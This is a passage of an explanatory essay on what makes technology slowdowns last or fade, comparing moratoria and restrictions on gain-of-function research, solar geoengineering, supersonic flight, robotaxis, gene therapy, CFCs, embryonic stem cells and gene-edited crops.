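# What determines whether a technology slowdown persists or fades

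## What is a technology slowdown, and when does it count as lasting?

A technology slowdown is a period in which people develop or use a technology more slowly than before, or more slowly than its makers planned, because of a rule, a norm, an accident or lost support. Slowdowns vary widely in length. In the mid-1970s biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and resumed them under safety guidelines within a couple of years. After the late 1970s, American utilities started almost no new nuclear reactors for three decades. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas's essay on whether anyone could hold back advanced AI, lists many technologies that people delayed or dropped, from atomic aircraft to a Soviet forerunner of the internet, even though many at the time thought they were inevitable.

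A restriction, meaning a rule, funding limit or norm that holds a technology back, is only one possible cause of a slowdown. Electric cars matched their rivals' share of the American market in the 1900s and then lost it, though no rule held them back. In Maas's account, buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Belief in a restriction that does not exist can also cause a slowdown. English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The late arrival of the flying shuttle does not count as a slowdown. It reached weavers in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, but nobody had been developing it at some earlier pace.

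It also matters whether a slowdown affects research, development or use. When European governments blocked new licences for genetically modified (GM) crops from 1999, they held back planting and import, while farmers elsewhere kept growing them. Limiting use leaves existing knowledge intact and often still growing, whereas limiting research stops people from learning things, including, in some cases, whether the feared danger is real.

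### Three durations

People can mean three things when they say how long a slowdown lasted. The life of the rule is the time a restriction stays in force, which official documents usually record. The dip in activity lasts until researchers, firms or users are doing as much as they did before, and it is measured by counting things such as experiments, licences or reactors under construction. The lag is how far a technology is behind where it would have been on its earlier path. Nobody can observe that path, so every figure for a lag is an estimate.

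These durations can differ. Suppose a field works at half speed for 24 months and then returns to its old speed. The dip ends after two years, but the field is 12 months behind where it would have been, and stays behind unless it works faster than its old speed for a while. A dip can end before the rule does if researchers find a workaround (a route to the same capability that the rule's wording, funding or territory does not cover). It can also outlast the rule if the people who knew how to do the work have left.

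A slowdown counts as lasting when the dip or lag persists, whether or not the rule is still in force. A ban can last thirty years and still slow the technology very little if the work moves abroad. Any judgement about whether a slowdown has lasted also needs a date, because restrictions sometimes come back. American policy on gain-of-function research shows both problems.

### The gain-of-function pause

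Gain-of-function research modifies an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The disputed part makes viruses more dangerous or more transmissible, largely to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, trace the dispute to 2011, when teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered H5N1 avian influenza so that it could pass between mammals. In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers declared a voluntary moratorium, or explicitly temporary suspension, of sixty days. In March they extended it indefinitely, and early in 2013, about a year after it began, they announced that work would resume in countries that had approved guidelines. Herzog and Parson think the researchers used the moratorium to try to calm the public while keeping control themselves, and that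 it failed at this.

Several safety lapses at American federal laboratories revived the alarm in 2014, and on 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for some research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make a virus more harmful to mammals, or more easily spread among them, by the respiratory route. The government asked researchers with other funding to stop such work voluntarily.

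In answers to researchers' questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) exempted from the pause computer modelling, experiments on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, and most influenza surveillance. Testing of naturally occurring viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also grant an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security. Ongoing projects funded by contracts stopped, but pausing was voluntary for those funded by grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, and Herzog and Parson put the number of affected experiments at about two dozen. Some researchers objected that even this narrow pause endangered routine work on seasonal flu vaccines and the response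 to MERS.

Officials planned to spend six months getting expert advice and three months writing a policy, and to end the pause when the policy was adopted. The pause instead lasted 38 months, until December 2017. Case-by-case review replaced it, and proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen needed special scrutiny before they could be funded.

The rule's duration is known exactly, and it was more than three times as long as planned. The dip in activity is much harder to date. It was never total, because there were exemptions and the terms for grant holders were voluntary. It also may not have ended in December 2017, since each returning project then had to pass a review. Estimating the lag would require knowing what some two dozen experiments would have found, and whether safer methods could have found it instead. The government had set out to compare those methods during the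 pause.

### The restriction returns

In 2018, an observer could reasonably have called the case a temporary slowdown that ended when the work resumed under regulation. But after the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, the White House widened the range of studies that needed special review, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new version deserved an A minus.

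On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Two days later, NIH stopped taking new applications for such work and announced that it would suspend current funding (*Implementation Update*, 2025). The effect on laboratories is less clear. Reason (2025) reported that September that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy, and saw signs that NIH was still funding risky virology. The suspension also affected research beyond the experiments that had started the argument. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report, it halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

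The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It bars federal money for research that could cause serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, weakening vaccine protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban covers any biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. Research that might produce one of the outcomes can receive federal money only if an independent board finds that it falls outside the definition. Purely computational work is still allowed unless it involves a country or organisation that the government lists as a concern. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but an interagency group is to consider ways of managing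 that too.

Scientists disagree about how much research the policy will stop. Lipsitch, in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thought it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins quoted by Huxiu, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Much depends on guidance that agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to write. Until that guidance exists and the review board is working, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project on hold. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of federal research rules, still showed those projects as paused and listed no such guidance from NIH.

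By then the 2025 suspension had run for more than eighteen months. Together with the voluntary pause and the 38-month halt that began in 2014, this meant that some part of this research had been under a declared halt for nearly six of the fifteen years since January 2012, though each halt covered different work. Ending the current suspension will not bring back the situation in 2018. Projects that pass review can go ahead, but those that meet the definition will move from a suspension to an indefinite prohibition, which officials must review at least every four years.

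### Three kinds of moratorium

Whether a pause ends with work resuming or becomes a ban depends partly on what the people who called for it wanted. The legal scholars Herzog and Parson compared twelve historical moratoria, seven from international diplomacy and five from disputed science and technology, and sorted them by purpose.

A risk-management moratorium gives researchers time to study a poorly understood danger and build controls. It should end when the assessment is complete and the controls are in place, as happened with recombinant DNA. Insiders often support such a pause, either because the danger worries them or because they fear outsiders will otherwise impose something worse.

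In a principled-conflict moratorium, opponents consider the act wrong in itself, so a finding that it is safe does not resolve their objection. The pause ends when political power shifts or when scientists find a way to avoid the disputed act. It can also become a permanent ban. Herzog and Parson found one pure example, the American halt to federal support for fetal research. That dispute continues, and in January 2026 NIH stopped funding research with fetal tissue from elective abortions, according to the Harvard tracker.

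Bargaining moratoria stop parties from taking tempting steps that would wreck a negotiation, and have less to do with the activity itself. They end when the parties reach agreement or, sometimes, when the dispute loses its importance. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61, which accompanied talks on a test ban, was one.

Just over half of the twelve cases fit one type cleanly. The most common mixture is worry about risk and objection on principle, which are hard to tell apart because opponents can present a moral objection as a concern about risk. Under the moratorium on commercial whaling, scientists repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without endangering them. Opponents responded by criticizing the methods and arguing that quotas were hard to enforce.

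In April 2016, while the federal pause was still in force, Herzog and Parson classed virus research as a clear case of risk management. The later history fits that classification less well. The 2026 policy is still based on risk, but under it the worst of this research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". If a project meets the definition, there is no obvious way for new evidence of safety to get it allowed unless the policy changes. The classification also covers only slowdowns that somebody declared, so it leaves out electric cars and the reactors that utilities stopped ordering.

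### The cases and the conditions

The cases in the table differ in all three durations, and in several the rule's dates are a poor guide to what followed.

| Case | Dates | What held it back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | Tokugawa era | Government restriction | Held for about 250 years |
| Electric cars | From the 1900s | Buyers' preference for petrol cars | Returned after about a century |
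| Nuclear weapons tests | 1958–61 | Moratorium during test-ban talks | Tests resumed |
| Recombinant DNA | Mid-1970s | Scientists' voluntary moratorium | Resumed under guidelines |
| Nuclear reactors, US | From the late 1970s | Cost, tighter rules, an accident | Almost no new starts for three decades |
| Dumping radioactive waste at sea | From 1983 | International moratorium | Became a permanent ban |
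| Human reproductive cloning | From 1997 | Ethical objection, health risks, funding limits | No confirmed birth |
| GM crops, Europe | 1999–2004 | Governments' refusal to license | Approvals resumed slowly; some national bans stayed |
| Embryonic stem cells, US | 2001–09 | Limits on federal funding | Eased; NIH paused approval of new cell lines in 2026 |
| H5N1 gain-of-function research | 2012–13 | Researchers' voluntary moratorium | Resumed after about a year |
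| Gain-of-function research, US | 2014–17 | Federal funding pause | Resumed under review |
| Gain-of-function research, US | From May 2025 | Federal suspension, then a funding ban | Still on hold in late November 2026 |

Nine conditions might explain the differences. Commercial value creates demand pull, the pressure to resume that comes from buyers and potential profits. Substitutes, which meet the same need by other means, can reduce that pressure, while workarounds let the restricted work continue under another description. The number of countries and firms able to go ahead affects leakage, the movement of an activity to places that a restriction does not cover. Governments may want the technology for themselves. Rules may outlast the alarm that produced them, and organised opponents may keep them in force. New evidence may remove the reason for a restriction or provide a new one. The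 loss of skills can hold back a technology even after every formal barrier has gone. Outside shocks, such as a war or an energy crisis, can change what a society is willing to risk.

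## Does commercial value end a slowdown?

Commercial value puts pressure on a slowdown when a particular firm or government expects its own gain to exceed the cost of complying with the restriction, defying it or getting it repealed. A technology can be worth a great deal to society and still have nobody pushing for it when the benefits go to millions of people who will never pay the developer.

An actor has a reason to push past a restriction when s × V − c is greater than K, where V is the technology's total value, s is the share of that value the actor can keep, c is the cost of building and running the technology, and K is the cost of the cheapest way past the restriction. Even a huge V makes little difference if s is close to zero. Repeal is also harder for one firm than for a whole industry, because the firm pays for the lobbying while its rivals benefit without paying.

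Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by over a month. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that this would have prevented thousands of deaths and been worth billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. Yet Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra from an earlier start, and a company that ignored medical ethics would have risked its reputation and perhaps its existence. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. If no company stood to gain much, the case is weak evidence about whether a restriction would hold against a company that did.

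### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In the most studied version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimated the benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and the direct cost at $1–10 billion, so the benefits would be at least a hundred times that cost. But the cooler climate would reach everyone, including countries that refused to pay for it.

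AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) considers who might gain enough from geoengineering to act alone. Oil companies could protect their market, but the net benefit looks marginal and they might face a backlash. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. A large country is the likeliest candidate, with a net gain of around $10 billion a year, so it is too strong to claim that nobody could profit. AI Impacts thinks large countries held back because too little research had shown that the risks were small. It attributes the lack of research to opposition from most climate scientists and to environmental groups that fought individual experiments.

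Law played little part in this. International law does not ban solar geoengineering, according to *SRM Bans and Moratoria* by SRM360, a website that covers the field. A 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity convention invited governments to consider prohibiting it, except for small experiments, but no country has prohibited it.

Harvard's small Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) had no product behind it, so no company had money at stake in defending it. The experiment would have released particles from a balloon and measured how they behaved. It would have been the world's first outdoor test of stratospheric aerosol injection, according to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). The university appointed an advisory committee in 2019, and the researchers suspended work in August 2023. The following March,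 *An Update on SCoPEx* (Shaw and Stock) announced that the principal investigator, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing the experiment. *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment* (Harvey, 2024) attributes the failure to hold field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Keutsch said it was time to focus on other avenues of research, Scientific American reported.

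Trying to patent part of a technology can also cause trouble. In 2012, a British team cancelled a test of delivery equipment that would have pumped water up a hose to a tethered balloon. One reason the team's leader gave was a patent application by people involved in the project.

The American-Israeli start-up Stardust Solutions is trying to make money from solar geoengineering. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million since 2023, mostly in a 2025 funding round, and is seeking patents on silica particles half a micron wide. A 2023 presentation to investors envisaged full-scale deployment as early as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year from governments, though the company says this no longer reflects its thinking. That revenue is at most 0.15 per cent of AI Impacts' estimate of the benefits, and near the bottom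 of its range for the cost. Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States and China, both potential customers, could stop anyone from deploying the technology. Stardust has few rules to comply with, and it published its own safety principles in April 2026, according to *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026).

Most of the money for solar geoengineering work has come from non-commercial funders. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts $267 million through 2025. Philanthropists gave 38 per cent, governments 33 per cent and commercial investors 29 per cent, with nearly all the commercial money going to Stardust. Funding in 2021–25 was eleven times the 2011–15 total. Another $154 million is committed from 2026 onwards, all of it from philanthropists or governments. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), which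 made a separate count, believes that the real amounts are probably at least three to four times higher than the payments it could trace.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest public programme, and announced £56.8 million for 22 projects in spring 2025. A year later, the programme's director reported in *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) that one team was pumping seawater onto Arctic sea ice to thicken it and another was continuing work on brightening marine clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. Teams planning three other outdoor experiments were still looking for sites. Neither of the two experiments under way puts particles into the stratosphere.

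Geoengineering research has therefore revived mainly on philanthropic and public money. An earlier revival had no commercial cause. AI Impacts found that scientists published one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when the prominent chemist Paul Crutzen broke an informal taboo, and more than 50 a year by 2009. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik. The field was still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

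### Supersonic passenger flight

Unlike solar geoengineering, whose enormous value is hard to capture, supersonic airliners had little value to begin with. The federal government was paying most of the cost of developing an American one, and Boeing abandoned its design when Congress ended the funding in 1971. In January 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, which burned a great deal of fuel to carry about a hundred passengers.

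The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil flight faster than sound over the United States only after that. Test flights had produced a public backlash against sonic booms, the thunder-like noise of an aircraft's shock waves reaching the ground. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), regulators could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so they prohibited the speed instead of limiting the noise.

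Few airlines had reason to fight the ban. It left ocean routes open, and even for those routes only two airlines bought Concorde. These were British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, and they retired it in 2003. The FAA tried several times to write takeoff and landing noise standards for future supersonic aircraft, but it withdrew its 1990 proposal in 1994 and set aside a 2020 proposal to work on an international standard.

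Commercial interest returned before the rule changed. United Airlines in 2021 and American Airlines in 2022 agreed to buy aircraft from Boom Supersonic, a start-up that planned to fly them at full speed over water. On 10 February 2025, Boom showed that repeal need not bring back the noise. Its test aircraft used Mach cutoff, in which the pilot flies at a speed and height where the atmosphere bends the shock waves away before they reach the ground. By then, repeal was more valuable to these companies and easier for the public to accept.

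In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. The deadline for a proposed rule was 3 December 2025, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, but the FAA published it on 2 July 2026. The rule would allow supersonic flight if the pressure from any boom stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Operators would have to show the FAA that they could meet the limit, but would no longer need permission for each test area. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 to force the change within a year, and a Senate committee approved a similar one in July.

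The ban was still in force on 25 August 2026, when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the repeal as pending. Under the current rule, civil aircraft may fly faster than sound over the United States only with a special authorisation, which the FAA grants for research and testing. The agency announced in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) that a second rule would follow later in the year.

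The FAA estimates that its proposal would save industry only about $1.6 million and the agency about $0.9 million in paperwork, and expects the main benefit to be regulatory certainty for manufacturers. It does not expect anyone to apply to certify a new type of aircraft because of this rule alone, since there are still no noise standards for takeoff and landing. More than fifty years after the ban, the pressure against it comes mostly from a few companies' hopes of future sales.

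### Self-driving cars

A robotaxi company collects a fare for every trip and saves the driver's wages, so the value is large and easy to capture. Two serious accidents each stopped the company involved, but the rest of the industry continued.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber halted its tests everywhere, and the state's governor barred the company from resuming them there. Toyota and Nvidia also paused their road tests. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, kept operating in the same metropolitan area and opened a paid service there that December. Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh the same month, but sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, two years later.

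On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting its vehicles' safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

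California left Waymo's permits in place. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week, about eight times as many as in May 2024. That month it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Uber now sells rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, so it earns money from driverless cars without developing them.

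GM's exit shows that a valuable market does not make it worthwhile for every firm to continue. A company in trouble may face years of extra spending to regain its permits while its competitors take the customers. The permit system also helped the industry, because officials could punish one company without stopping the others. A statewide ban on driverless cars would have been a much harder test of demand pull. The industry was also years behind its own plans for reasons that had little to do with accidents. GM postponed a commercial service planned for 2019 because the cars were not ready.

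### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, usually carried by a modified virus called a vector. Successful treatments can sell for very high prices, but they took a long time to arrive. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died on 17 September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused him with an adenovirus vector that provoked a massive immune reaction. American regulators approved their first gene therapies in 2017.

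Fear, regulation and immature vectors could all explain those eighteen years, and the number of trials helps to distinguish between them. If fear had been the main cause, patients and researchers should have abandoned the field and new trials should have collapsed. If regulation had been the main cause, trials should have dropped when officials halted them and recovered when officials let them restart. If immature vectors had been the main cause, many trials should have kept running, but few should have led to approval.

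The *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s worldwide register of trials fits the last explanation best. It lists well over 100 new trials in 1999, slightly under 100 in 2000, and roughly 80 to 120 in most years of the following decade. About four in five of the trials on the register in 2012 were in the earliest stages, which mainly test safety, and only around one in twenty were the large late-stage trials that usually precede approval.

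Regulators halted some trials after vectors failed. The American Food and Drug Administration stopped the Pennsylvania institute's trials in January 2000. Inquiries found that researchers using adenovirus vectors had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to the NIH, and oversight tightened. In January 2003 the agency halted 27 trials after children in a French study of an immune disorder developed leukaemia. In that study and a similar British one, 5 of 20 children eventually developed leukaemia, because the virus had inserted its genes next to genes that drive cancer.

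None of the three therapies approved in 2017 used the delivery method that killed Gelsinger. Two of them, Kymriah and Yescarta, modify a cancer patient's immune cells outside the body. The third, Luxturna, uses a different virus to deliver a small dose to the retina. Novartis licensed the work behind Kymriah in 2012, after a Pennsylvania team reported striking remissions in a few leukaemia patients. No ban had to be repealed before the company could invest.

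Trial counts are limited evidence because they weight small and large studies equally and do not record how much money investors withheld. The number of new trials grew quickly until 1999 and then levelled off, so Gelsinger's death may have prevented some growth even though activity dipped only slightly. But the number would also have levelled off if the field was failing to find safe vectors.

Delay also reduces what a future product is worth. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a dollar received in eighteen years is worth about 18 cents today. Approval does not guarantee sales either. European regulators approved Glybera, a treatment for a very rare disorder of fat metabolism, in 2012. Its maker priced it at around €1 million, sold it for one patient and let the licence lapse in 2017.

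### Can a slowdown lower the value?

Investors value a technology by what they expect it to earn, and a slowdown lowers that expectation, so low value may be a result of the slowdown as well as a cause. AI Impacts describes this kind of circle in geoengineering, where opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and nobody has shown this because opponents have blocked experiments. Preventing use can also stop costs from falling, as happened with nuclear power.

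One way to check whether a restriction caused a slowdown is to look at demand before the restriction, or in places it did not reach. Demand for supersonic flight was weak in both cases. Pan Am and TWA had dropped Concorde before the ban, and airlines showed little interest in it for the ocean routes that stayed open. Still, the ban closed off routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and because it prohibited speed instead of noise, manufacturers had little reason to develop quieter aircraft. The ban probably prolonged a slowdown that had already begun.

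Accidents involving self-driving cars destroyed value for particular firms. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, a year after the Cruise accident and two months before GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. The evidence from gene therapy is less clear because investors were worried about safety and disappointed with the results at the same time, but they returned when treatments worked.

The objection is strongest for geoengineering, where the evidence a buyer would need is still missing. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) sets out 45 research activities because, six decades after the first papers, no one knows whether the world could use sunlight reflection responsibly. Favourable answers would make a government more willing to buy it and other governments less likely to object. But even a proven method would cool countries that refused to pay, so a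 company like Stardust would still depend on a few governments to pay for everyone.

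## Do substitutes and workarounds weaken a restriction or settle it?

Whether a firm tries to get past a restriction depends on how much value it could keep by doing so and how much the cheapest way past would cost. A substitute makes the restricted technology worth less, so the restriction is easier to keep. A workaround lowers the cost of getting past the restriction, and if it is cheap enough, the restriction no longer holds firms back.

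A rule may formally remain in place whether people turn to a substitute or a workaround, because those with a good substitute have no reason to fight it and those with an easy workaround have little. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether anyone is still doing what the rule restricts.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had more than half of US CFC production capacity, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, it lobbied against regulation, as *There's Money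 in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts.

CFCs were easy to replace in aerosol cans. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them as propellants, and other consumer goods companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In August 1977 Congress passed a ban on CFC aerosols, to take effect by 1978. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, points out that companies already had cheap alternatives such as pump-action sprays, so the change cost almost nothing and needed little research.

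European governments rejected the American approach of banning CFCs in aerosols, and their producers kept selling CFCs for that use. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American manufacturers lost about 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban. By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosol use.

Refrigeration was a harder problem. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements, but all were too toxic or expensive. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in more regulation. DuPont stopped funding research on alternatives. Richard Heckert, a senior DuPont executive, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

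British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 the DuPont scientists Joe Steed and Mack McFarland began a review and found that growing CFC production would seriously deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they modelled. Steed also expected strict American regulation unless the industry acted. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits. In the *DuPont position statement on the chlorofluorocarbon/ozone/greenhouse issues* (1986), the company estimated that producers could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years if they had an incentive to do so, which neither the market nor regulators had yet provided.

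DuPont also had a financial reason to change sides. Its main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and it expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much and face fewer competitors. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase because the refrigerant was a small part of their costs. But no customer would pay the higher price while CFCs were freely available, so DuPont needed a worldwide restriction to create a market for the replacements. A DuPont manager later said in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that companies in this industry make their money at the beginning and end of a product's life.

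In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998. They restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban imports from them of goods made with those substances. A company therefore had little to gain by moving its factory outside the treaty, since it would lose its customers in member countries. The economist Scott Barrett credits these measures with solving the problem of enforcement.

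DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would phase out CFCs. Governments amended the protocol in 1990 and 1992 to replace its 50 per cent cut with a complete ban, and within a decade of the protocol, production and consumption had fallen by more than 80 per cent. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, credit the protocol with halting 99 per cent of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

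### Did the substitutes come before the treaty?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives to CFCs before the Montreal Protocol of 1987. If he is right, the treaty confirmed a change that industry had already chosen, and other restrictions may have to wait until substitutes happen to be available. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the protocol was pushing industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. If so, a restriction can bring about the substitutes that allow it to last.

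Dugoua tested these accounts by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared these molecules with hazardous air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the candidates before 1987, and the numbers were not rising. She estimates that after the treaty, patents mentioning them increased by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A different method, using a weighted comparison group of other molecules, gave increases of 135 and 180 per cent.

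Patenting rose gradually after governments signed the agreement, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been keeping finished inventions secret, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed. Dugoua also found a similar rise for molecules with no use in consumer products, so she doubts that pressure from shoppers explains the increase.

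Both methods show a large increase, but their numbers differ so much that the size of the effect is uncertain. Separating the treaty's effect from that of other events in the same years is harder. Scientists established in March 1988 that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, and DuPont had expected strict domestic rules before any treaty existed, so some of the new research might have happened without an agreement. But the expectation of some restriction does seem to have mattered, since DuPont dropped its research when the threat of regulation receded and called for incentives when the threat returned.

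Sunstein and Benedick are each partly right. Chemists had known about the candidate molecules for decades, because a good replacement had to resemble a CFC, but they still had to learn how toxic the molecules were and how they behaved. Engineers also had to adapt or replace equipment. Cheap measures such as recycling and using CFCs more efficiently made the modest 1987 target acceptable. In Dugoua's account, the research that followed made a complete ban possible by lowering the expected cost of going further.

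The first replacements for CFCs, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still destroyed ozone, though less of it, and Multinational Monitor (1990) accused DuPont of hiding this behind a new name. Their successors, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. McFarland, one of the scientists behind DuPont's review, acknowledged this in his slides on *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*. Governments later extended the treaty's controls to both groups, and DuPont backed the phase-out of HFCs as well. If the treaty had covered only the original CFCs, HCFCs could have become a permanent way around it.

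### Embryonic stem cells

American limits on embryonic stem cell research led first to workarounds and later to a substitute. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and researchers usually obtain them by destroying an embryo a few days old. In the mid-1990s, an NIH panel recommended federal funding for some embryo research, but its members and NIH's advisers worried that the incoming Republican majority in Congress would block it, according to The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates*.

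In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. This was the first time the federal government had funded such research, as Furman, Murray and Stern note in *Growing Stem Cells*, although opponents called the policy a ban.

Because the policy limited only federal money, scientists could legally create and study new stem cell lines with money from other sources. This was expensive because they had to raise private funds and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute in California, said he was limiting his work in the field. States offered another source of money. In November 2004, Californians voted to let their state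 borrow $3 billion for stem cell research.

American research output on human embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level that Furman and colleagues would have expected without the federal funding limits. They found that the shortfall was concentrated in 2001–03 and then shrank, although the limits stayed in place until President Obama lifted them in March 2009. ITIF (2012), a Washington think tank that favours public research spending, cites the shortfall as evidence that private money does not make up for federal cuts, but the fact that it shrank while the limits were still in place weakens that argument.

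California's programme cannot have started the recovery, because voters approved it only in late 2004 and lawsuits delayed most of the money until 2007. The recovery came from researchers at elite American institutions and those with international partners. A rich university could pay for a second laboratory, and a scientist elsewhere could join a team in a country with looser rules. Researchers with neither option had more reason to leave the field. The restriction therefore had a more lasting effect on who did the research than on how much Americans published. The estimated shortfall is less certain than the change in who was publishing, because it depends on a judgement about what American scientists would otherwise have produced.

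The substitute appeared in 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned skin cells from mice into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. The following year, his team and another in Wisconsin did the same with human cells. The method did not require destroying embryos, so it offered the kind of way out that Herzog and Parson describe for conflicts of principle, in which scientists avoid the disputed act.

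Reprogrammed cells did not end the conflict over embryonic ones. Laboratories kept using embryonic cells, partly as the standard for judging the reprogrammed ones, and the federal limits ended because the presidency changed hands. The dispute was still going on two decades after the invention, when NIH decided in 2026 to pause approval of new embryonic lines. A partial substitute can also help people who want a restriction, since they can ask why anyone still needs the original.

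### Gene-edited crops in the European Union

Whether gene-edited plants were a way around European law depended on how Europe defined a genetically modified organism (GMO). Most GM crops carry a gene from another species, and European rules require developers to get them authorised after a risk assessment, and to label and monitor them. Editing tools such as CRISPR, first described in 2012, can instead change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point. Plant breeders have used radiation to cause random mutations since the 1950s, and the EU's 2001 directive exempted this method.

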